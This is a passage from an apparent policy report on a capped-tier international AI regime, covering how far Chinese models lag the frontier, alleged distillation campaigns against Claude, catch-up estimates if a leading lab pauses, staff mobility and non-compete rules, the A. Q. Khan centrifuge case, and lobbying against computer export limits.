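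| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese models with the frontier, average | 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, CAISI's own tests | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's figures, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
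| scaling01, July 2026 | Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | 9–11 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, computer security | 6–7 months |

The private tests, security tests and forward-looking estimates are the most relevant to a regime concerned with dangerous capabilities. They mostly suggest a gap of six to 11 months.

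### The record of distillation

Some of the progress behind these figures came from American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competitors. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

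The three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot also collected material on data analysis and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. Allouah and colleagues found that hiding a model's reasoning slowed imitators in the laboratory, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have already tried to get around this.

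The companies reached Claude through resellers who spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. If a top lab sold access to its newest model, other companies would probably try to distill it just as quickly.

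SCSP reports that in June Anthropic alleged a larger case, attributing 28.8 million exchanges made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, two months after Anthropic had announced stronger defences. SCSP describes all these counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, but it also has the only complete records.

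Not every exchange yields a useful training example, since many exchanges may belong to one long task and developers throw away poor answers. The number of exchanges is still large compared with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models in 2025, although DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges are few by that comparison.

In September 2026, US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*. Two months later, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes distillation as a mainstream industrial practice in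 China, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material.

Much of that work is small in scale and openly published. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. In 2025 Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying once for an answer to a hard question and reusing it. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

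### Official responses

US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the collection could be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they don't tell companies to copy American models.

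The defence has some force. Distillation is legal, and American companies routinely apply it to their own models. Borrowing also goes in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. But Anthropic's complaint is about deception and broken terms of service, and a general defence of distillation does not answer it.

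The founding treaty of a two-tier regime could settle what is allowed. If it only prohibited "theft", capped labs and the top lab would probably repeat the argument from Chengdu. The treaty would have to specify whether a capped lab may train on any output of the top lab's models, including outputs that a customer bought legally and passed on.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

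The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is closer to Washington's. In its February statement, Anthropic attributed Chinese progress "in significant part" to American models, and in a later post describing two scenarios for 2028, it also credited Chinese talent and loopholes in the chip controls.

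The timing doesn't fit distillation as the only explanation for changes in the gap. The gap in ECI points narrowed fastest between September 2023 and January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, and then widened again during 2025. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone announcing it, as the Shanghai paper suggests. SCSP accepts that benchmark results cannot separate home-grown progress from gains due to distillation.

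The question is hard to answer even for a single model, such as Kimi K3. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, attributes its strength to Moonshot successfully scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. mtslive, in *America First*, is sure that Kimi K3 borrows something from American models but does not think this explains all of its abilities, and adds that American labs have adopted important techniques from Chinese ones. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but it is also easier to follow a known direction than to find one, and developers can train for the index's visible tasks.

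Distillation can give a model a particular skill cheaply, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments student models still performed far below their teachers on long agent tasks. It also cannot replace a large base model, and Chinese developers trained their own. Distillation has plausibly shortened the lag by some months, mostly in skills such as programming that the campaigns targeted. Nobody can say how many months, because there is no comparable developer with the same chips and staff but no access to American models.

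### What would happen if the leader slowed down

On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current lag is a poor guide to policy. They want American companies to slow down so that safety and security research can catch up, so they consider it more important to ask how large the gap would be after a slowdown.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from Chinese compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning staff, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work. If most progress is home-grown, a leader that stops will soon lose its lead, but if most of it derives from the leader, the follower will slow down too. They single out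 distillation because it may have a large effect and because companies can do something about it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had similarly argued in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Mtslive also expects an American slowdown to slow the development of open models elsewhere.

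Gan's model of a halted leader, in which the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose the gap has been steady at G months, so the follower has been advancing as fast as the leader, and call the home-grown share of that speed h. If the leader halts and the follower can still copy from it, then:

time to catch up = G × ln(1/h) / (1 − h)

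With G = 6 and h = 0.19, this gives Gan's own result of about twelve months. If the leader also cuts off all copying when it halts, the follower has only its own research, and the time becomes G / h. For a gap of eight months, as in CAISI's estimate, the results are:

| Home-grown share of the follower's speed | Leader halts, copying continues | Leader halts, copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 months | 32 months |
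| 50% | 11 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 11 months |

The shares are illustrative because nobody knows the true share. In every case in the table, a halted leader's lead would last longer than the measured lag, and closing off its models would extend the lead most when the follower depends heavily on the leader. A top lab that paused for safety reasons but kept selling access would lose much of the time its pause was meant to provide.

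Some of what a follower gets from the leader remains useful after the leader stops. Smuggled chips keep working, as do training environments the follower has already bought. American models already on sale would continue to help Chinese programmers unless their owners withdrew them. This calculation should count all such inputs as part of the home-grown share. That share is therefore probably higher than tilmanr and Schaeffer's division suggests at first sight, and the time is correspondingly shorter.

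If the leader slowed to half its former speed instead of halting, and the follower's home-grown share were 25%, the gap would eventually settle at about 2.7 months of progress at the old speed. The follower would still be 5.3 months behind on the calendar, because the leader would now take twice as long to cover the same distance. A regime that tracked only the lag in calendar months would therefore miss half of the lead it had lost. If the home-grown share were above 50%, the follower would overtake the leader.

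Parrack is more optimistic about the American position, because a country that slows down keeps its chips. He estimates that a 3.5-to-one compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the relation is a power law, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American lab could then use only twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival does, stay about 1.4 times as fast, and use the rest for safety and security. He also warns that the lead is illusory if a rival can distil the models or steal their weights overnight, and he counts time to improve security among the benefits of going slower.

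This argument would apply to an international lab only if it had more research compute than its rivals. Chip controls give American companies that advantage, but a cap on single training runs would not give it to the international lab. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not. Capped labs could also pool their compute, and if there were dozens of them, together they might have many more chips for experiments than the international lab. To pause safely, the international lab would then need either a limit on the capped labs' total compute or a way to resume quickly.

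### Lessons for a capped tier

During 2025, several leading Chinese models resembled the products of a capped lab. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking each took between 4.0 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Between January and November, the best ECI score among models of that size rose by about six points. That is roughly 7.5 points a year, or about half the speed of the frontier. This agrees with the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for progress at constant compute. All of the gain came by July, so the rate depends a lot on which months are measured.

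Following developers trailed the leaders by less time than the catch-up formula would suggest. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after using about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 had practically the same score with an eighth of the compute. At g = 3, a follower should need 1.9 years to make up an eightfold difference, and even at g = 60 it should need six months. This is only one pair of models, and their scores are uncertain. DeepSeek may have been the more efficient developer, or it may have benefited from distillation and the quick spread of methods. Whatever the reasons, an international lab whose models and methods were as exposed as those of American companies could not count on the lead that the formula predicts from its compute advantage.

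The record on relative separation is still fairly encouraging. American developers have led the ECI continuously since 2023, even though their Chinese rivals are talented and had smuggled chips and distilled data. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected China to lag by three to six months through 2028, with compute as the deciding reason. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that denying compute does not preserve a gap, and cites a fall in the gap from 12–14 months to two or three. The security and private tests make the lower figures doubtful. But the leaders' training runs and research budgets were growing fast throughout this period, so the record doesn't show whether a cautious top lab would have kept the same lead.

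The outlook for an absolute ceiling is much worse. In July 2026, Kimi K3 could not take control of a target computer in any of the government evaluators' tasks. Bogaart and colleagues report that in November, Epoch AI found that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. These results show that a model from the following group can be months behind and still be dangerous, although they do not measure four months of progress because the tests differ in difficulty. If a treaty had set its ceiling below GLM 5.3's ability, a lead of any size would not have prevented the breach.

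CEPA expects efforts to keep advanced AI from China to fail within a handful of years, partly because China will eventually make its own advanced chips. The AI Futures Project expects significant domestic production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforces its controls strictly. A treaty cap would still apply after a country learned to make its own chips, because it would cover all training runs regardless of hardware. But unlike chip controls, it would need the continuing consent of the states it restrained.

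## What happens when staff move between organisations

Even if the top lab sold no access to its models, its methods would still spread through staff who leave. Researchers remember what they have worked on, and most eventually take another job. How much this shortens the top lab's lead depends on what they know and whether a capped lab could use it.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

An employee who copies model weights or source code is stealing, and the lab can search its computer logs for evidence, but a researcher who takes only what they remember leaves no such trace. Knowing that a method worked lets the new employer concentrate on it instead of trying ten others. Knowing what failed can save even more compute, because developers rarely publish their dead ends. Staff also bring practical skill. Pilz and colleagues point out that training on very large amounts of compute is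 a hard engineering problem that takes talented people, so chips alone do not guarantee a strong model.

Information that departing staff remember is hard to protect by law. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that property rights are only a partial barrier, because it is hard to define a piece of information and distinguish it from similar ones. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a former employee to reveal secrets, but the employer can seldom detect or prove a breach. Many employers therefore add a non-compete clause, which bars the employee from joining a competitor, often for a year or two.

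### What is useful below the cap

Some of the top lab's knowledge would be almost useless to a capped lab, and the amount depends on the cap. At 40% of their rated speed, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 320,000 of them three months. Some chips are always failing on a cluster of that size, so engineers need ways to keep the run going. A lab under the most permissive proposed cap would need those methods, but a lab under the strictest one never would.

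The table gives rough judgements, based partly on the evidence about which methods depend on scale.

| What the researcher knows | Use under a cap of 10^24 FLOP | Use under a cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| How to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working on one run | Almost none | High |
| Algorithms that pay off only in runs above 10^27 FLOP | Almost none | Little |
| How to filter and generate training data | High | High |
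| How to set up reinforcement learning | Some, if the model can already solve a few of the problems | High |
| Which small experiments failed | High | High |

Capped labs would gain more from the international lab's work on data and on small, efficient models than from the details of its largest runs, so the secrets of that work most need protection. But a state that plans to break or leave the treaty would also want to know how to carry out the large runs.

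### Turnover at today's AI labs

Even the AI companies that are best at keeping staff lose them quickly. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later. The rate was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people kept leaving at the same pace, Anthropic would lose 43% of its recruits within five years of hiring them, and OpenAI would lose 63%.

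Many staff who leave an AI lab go straight to a rival. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Colleagues also tend to follow one another, and as a group they can rebuild a method that none of them fully knows. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him shortly afterwards.

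The same thing happens in China. Nearly 70 specialists left the Seed team, which builds ByteDance's main models, within a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). About 30 went to Tencent, where they work on computing infrastructure, data engineering and image models. One of them now runs Tencent's team for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

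Some researchers go back to a former employer, taking with them what they learned elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in January that three founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI. Secrets may even leak before anyone changes jobs, which a non-compete clause would not prevent. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

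Nobody has measured how many months any of these recruits saved their new employers, and there are only hints about how fast methods spread. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first reasoning models arrived, which suggests that a leader's unpublished method may stay exclusive for only a short time. The four months do not measure the effect of staff moves, because DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself or learned from other models' outputs. DeepMind now holds back some sensitive papers for six months, so its managers apparently think even half a year's head start is worth having.

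Secrecy of this kind makes job changes a more important way for knowledge to spread, because a rival that cannot read about a method has to hire someone who knows it. It may also make researchers more likely to leave. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay offers and low morale, so the rules are at most part of the explanation. But a top lab that classified most of its work would require much more secrecy than DeepMind does.

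### What patents show about people who move

Economists can follow inventors through patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer, and cite the earlier inventions they build on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) used patents to study important semiconductor inventions. It found that knowledge circulated locally only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley, and more so where engineers often moved between nearby firms. In the 1970s, Silicon Valley's electronics firms lost more than 35% of their staff each year.

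A pattern like this does not prove that the moves spread the knowledge, since a firm may hire an engineer because it already intends to enter that engineer's field. To address part of this problem, Singh and Agrawal took patents from 1981 to 1990 whose inventors later changed firms, and matched each with a similar patent whose inventor stayed put. They compared how often the hiring firm cited the two patents before and after the move. Hiring the inventor increased the firm's use of that person's earlier inventions by about 202%.

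Patents are public, so the hiring firm could have read these ideas before it hired the inventor. It used them much more afterwards, which suggests that written descriptions leave out a lot. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work, and their share stayed high for years. Inventors who had not worked with the recruit accounted for only about a third. One departing researcher may therefore give a capped lab a productive new project without passing on everything the top lab knows. But the comparison with AI is loose, because patent citations do not track secrets and a researcher can sometimes explain a training method to colleagues in an afternoon.

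### How much non-competes slow people down

The best-known test of non-compete clauses comes from Michigan. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that, apparently by accident, repealed a 1905 ban on such clauses. One local lawyer recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Employers could suddenly enforce the clauses, for reasons unrelated to how often inventors were changing jobs.

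Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce noncompete clauses, before Michigan began enforcing them. They counted a move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers, and found 27,478 moves within states. After adjusting for factors such as the inventor's field and the size of the firm, they estimated that the change in the law cut Michigan inventors' rate of moving by 19.8% relative to the other states, excluding the car industry.

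The rate fell more for specialists, by an additional 12.4% for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated an inventor's work was in a few technical fields. Researchers who know how to train very large models are specialists of this kind, so non-competes might restrict them more than they restrict the average inventor.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Michigan inventors' mobility still grew, but more slowly than it did elsewhere. *The Case for Noncompetes* (Barnett and Sichelman, 2020) argues that the widely cited studies do not show that noncompetes reduce mobility or innovation. (This Barnett is a legal scholar, not the MIRI researcher.) *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (Carlino, 2021) studies the same change in Michigan and finds little support for the common view that enforcement discourages start-ups.

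More recent studies of changes in several states' laws found effects in the same direction as Marx and colleagues did. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that stricter enforcement led firms to invest more in research but produce fewer patents, and that inventors moved less and spread less knowledge. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) also found less innovation, with the largest losses among the most novel patents.

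The slower spread of knowledge, which these economists treat as a harm, is the purpose of the rule in a two-tier regime. But the top lab would also miss some new ideas if the people who had them were less willing or less free to join it.

### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Urenco is one of the closest parallels to an international lab with a dangerous technology to protect. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set it up by treaty to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent.

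India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year his employers had him translate documents on the advanced German centrifuges, and for 16 days he had unsupervised access to them. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, adds that he took documents home and asked staff to photograph drawings for him. The Dutch moved him off centrifuge work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers.

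Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after Khan's departure, in a machine adapted from a German design he had worked with. Khan says a weapon was ready by December 1984 (Aftergood 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). Stolen documents, personal knowledge and contacts all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate. Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes Khan as a brilliant buyer and organiser rather than a great technologist, so his list of suppliers may have mattered as much as his knowledge of centrifuges.

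It is also hard to say how many years Khan saved Pakistan. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few technical staff and resources. On that evidence, Pakistan would probably have built centrifuges eventually without Khan, and he brought the date forward. Controls on knowledge may likewise delay a capped lab without stopping it.

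The affair exposed several weaknesses that an international lab could share. The three partners were supposed to agree before anyone from another country saw the designs, but a Dutch security officer did not tell the joint commission about Khan. Khan's motives may also have changed after he was hired, so a background check in 1972 might have found nothing. After he went home, he and his intermediaries kept asking former colleagues for more information. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeals court overturned his conviction because he had never received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case because they could not serve one in Pakistan. MAGIC's threat of prison would be just as weak against a scientist whose own government protected him.

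### Staffing an international lab

Unlike Khan, who was not supposed to see the designs, many of the top lab's scientists would be authorised to see its methods. Hausenloy and colleagues want to select staff partly for international representation. Some would probably be secondees, whom a national lab or government lends for a few years and expects back. A secondee's obvious next job would be at a capped lab, which MAGIC's non-compete clause would forbid. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion may conflict with security, and suggest that many states take part in the moratorium while only a few take part in the most advanced research.

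Staff would also move from the capped labs to the international lab. Movement between labs can strongly favour one of them. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Top researchers told Axios that they care a great deal about access to computing power, and only the international lab could offer the largest training runs. It might therefore hire away the capped labs' best people and learn their methods, which would widen its lead.

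MAGIC would not appeal to every researcher. Some change jobs to get shares in a company before it goes public, and a treaty organisation has no shares to offer. Others want influence over what gets built, or the freedom to choose their own approach, and a lab as cautious as MAGIC might frustrate them. Governments may also object to paying for an institution that hires away their best scientists and then stops them from working in the same field when they come home.

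### Personnel rules and their costs

To compare the possible rules, suppose N people at the top lab know a method, a share m of them moves to capped labs each year, and one person is enough to pass it on. If people leave independently, the expected time until the first one moves is 1/(N × m) years. A waiting period before the new job adds its full length to that time, provided everyone obeys it and keeps quiet in the meantime.

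| Rule | People who know the method | Share moving each year | Expected time until the method arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 10 weeks |
| Non-compete that cuts moves by a fifth | 100 | 4% | 13 weeks |
| One-year waiting period | 100 | 5% | 1 year and 10 weeks |
| Knowledge divided into small groups | 10 | 5% | 2 years |
| Small groups and a waiting period | 10 | 5% | 3 years |

The numbers of people and the 5% are invented, and colleagues who leave together or talk to friends would shorten all these times. Still, deterring a fifth of moves, as in Michigan, barely helps when many people know the secret. Reducing the number who know and making sure that those who leave wait would help more. These delays would add to the diffusion delay, and so to the top lab's lead.

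A paid waiting period is affordable. ChinaTechNews puts the top annual pay of Chinese AI specialists at about $2.8 million. If 100 people left the top lab each year and all earned that much, paying each of them for a year would cost $280 million, which is little compared with what leading companies spend on AI. Persuading ambitious people to accept a year away from a fast-moving field is harder. After Michigan began enforcing noncompete clauses, technical professionals in the state became more likely to switch industries and earned less when they did, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016).

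Some staff would leave the regime altogether. In Michigan Public's *Non-compete clauses contribute to Michigan brain drain, study says* (2015), Marx says that non-competes cause some of the best workers to leave the state. A waiting period could likewise push the top lab's former scientists to countries outside the treaty, where labs would have no cap. Strict rules might then send knowledge to the places where it could do the most harm. To prevent this, as many countries as possible would need to enforce the waiting period.

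Non-compete clauses may still have some effect where enforcement is patchy. Starr's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute, cites surveys in which workers turned down competitors' offers because of a non-compete about as often in states that do not enforce the clauses as in states that do. Many wrongly believed that a court would hold them to the contract. Telling them the truth made them more open to offers, and a government that wanted its scientists back would certainly do the same.

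Security clearances can also fail by checking for the wrong risk. In Khan's case, the Dutch system checked whether someone could be trusted with secret documents, and officials assumed that anyone who passed could also see technology useful for making weapons. An international lab would also need to check, both before and after hiring, whether a person's home government might want the knowledge. Hausenloy and colleagues propose strict background checks and continued monitoring of scientists' private lives. Such checks would probably fall hardest on people from the states that other members trust least, and those states might see them as discrimination.

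Dividing knowledge between small groups has the largest effect in the calculation, but it would slow the research because scientists could not learn from failures in other groups. It would also hinder safety reviewers, who need to understand the whole system. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and restricting safety research could limit innovation. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project with the British mission, passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

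The arrangement with the fewest drawbacks is probably to vary the rules with the kind of knowledge. Permanent staff who accept a long paid wait before moving could do the work on data and efficient small models, which capped labs could use at once. Secondees could test finished models, study their safety and, under a strict cap, even help run the largest training jobs, then go home after a short wait or none. Their governments would have to accept that secondees returned without the methods the national labs most wanted.

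## How other limits fared under lobbying

Strict personnel rules would protect the top lab's methods but could not stop member states from raising the cap. Nearly every capped lab would have a reason to ask for a higher cap, and the governments deciding would often be funding or taxing the labs that asked. No AI treaty has a record to study, but governments have set numerical limits on fast computers, a pesticide and, recently, AI itself, and official documents show who asked for relief and what they got.

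### Who would ask, and what they might get

Defence ministries would probably have the most influence with their own governments. They could argue that a country cannot depend on a foreign-run lab for its security, and that international inspectors should not see military projects. National champions, the companies a government favours for economic reasons, would complain that the cap holds them back while their best customers turn to the international lab. Hospitals and research institutes could argue that a looser cap would help patients and lead to discoveries. A state that suspected a rival of cheating would say that obeying the cap only put it at a disadvantage, and it might be right. Other members would find the accusation hard to check if the evidence came from spies.

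Lobbying could lead to a higher cap, a carve-out for certain purposes, a licence for one firm or a narrower definition of training. A higher cap would help every capped lab. If the international lab uses 10 times the compute the cap allows and efficiency triples each year, tripling the cap would shorten the catch-up time from 2.1 years to 1.1.

A carve-out keeps the cap at the same level but exempts some kinds of work, such as medical research. Inspectors have to keep the exemption narrow, and a large model trained on both biology and ordinary text is hard to classify. A licence for one firm could weaken the cap more than it appears to, because other capped labs could distil that firm's larger model and their governments could demand equal treatment.

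Narrowing the definition of training is the hardest change to notice. The Institute for Law & AI says there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning. Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data also count. If a capped lab used half its permitted compute for pre-training and half for later stages, and the regime stopped counting the later stages, the lab could double its pre-training run and do any amount of reinforcement learning under the same cap.

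### American limits on computer exports

Fast computers can simulate nuclear explosions and help engineers design missiles, so the United States requires a licence to export the most powerful ones to certain countries. Until 2006 it measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces how the limit changed. The figures below from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

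| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Technical change explains much of this. A new desktop computer in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so under the 1994 limit exporters would have needed licences for ordinary desktops. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster. GAO, which audits for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2000) that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It concluded that the controls were ineffective, though experts told it that running a home-made cluster was harder than building one.

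Computer makers argued that the export controls cost them sales, especially in newly industrialising countries, and that foreign competitors would supply whatever they could not. They also argued that exports helped national security because the profits paid for the research that kept America ahead. The sums at stake were modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculate that China bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2001, and the controlled machines made up an even smaller share.

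Lobbying played a larger part in the increase to 190,000 MTOPS than in the earlier increases. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), it began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign firms would capture the Chinese market unless the limit was raised. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would produce such servers, but only Unisys was making one when GAO checked that May.

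The Commerce Department could have studied foreign supply itself. Its officials told GAO they had not because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. In 2001 the department received only 16 applications to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. The department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but maintained that clusters had made effective control impossible. A few months earlier, a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

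The limit was meant to keep militarily useful computers from potential adversaries, but by 2002 it largely failed to. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons had concluded in 2001 that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The new limit was 19 times that figure. Computers at or below it met 98% of the Pentagon's own computing needs. Defence officials told the auditors they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what an adversary could do with the machines.

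Congress had tried to make such increases harder. A 1997 law required the president to report on foreign supply, possible military uses and the effect on national security before each change. The auditors found the reports inadequate in 2000 and 2002, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the same of the report on the January 2001 increase. In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new formula and set a new limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the report did not meet the law's requirements. All these changes went ahead, and the reporting requirement did little to restrain the president because inadequate reports had no consequences.

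The computer rules also distinguished between civilian and military uses, which worked badly. From 1996 a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military buyer only up to 2,000. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and a Chinese military research institute bought one from a distributor in Hong Kong. American officials were supposed to visit exported machines to see who was using them, but in January 2002 they had about 700 checks outstanding, and the Chinese government decided when the visits could happen. Washington had already dropped the distinction in 2000. It would be even harder to enforce for AI, because someone could copy a hospital's model and send the file to a weapons laboratory.

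When one country loosened its limit, it also put pressure on its partners. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, were still at 28,000. American firms could then sell a wider range of machines without a licence than their competitors could. The EU complained that Washington had not consulted it. If one member of an AI treaty relaxed the cap for its own labs, the other members' labs would have a similar grievance and a stronger reason to ask for the same.

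### Methyl bromide

The most encouraging precedent is the phase-out of methyl bromide, a gas that growers use to kill pests in soil and that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it from 2005 and developing countries from 2015, but the parties could exempt uses they judged critical. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualified only if a government determined that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

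At first, exemptions nearly defeated the ban on methyl bromide. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), American agribusiness companies pressed for them, while environmental groups and other parties to the treaty objected. For 2005, the first year of the ban, the United States asked to keep using 39% of its baseline and got 37%. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005* lists 2,865 tonnes for American tomato fields alone.

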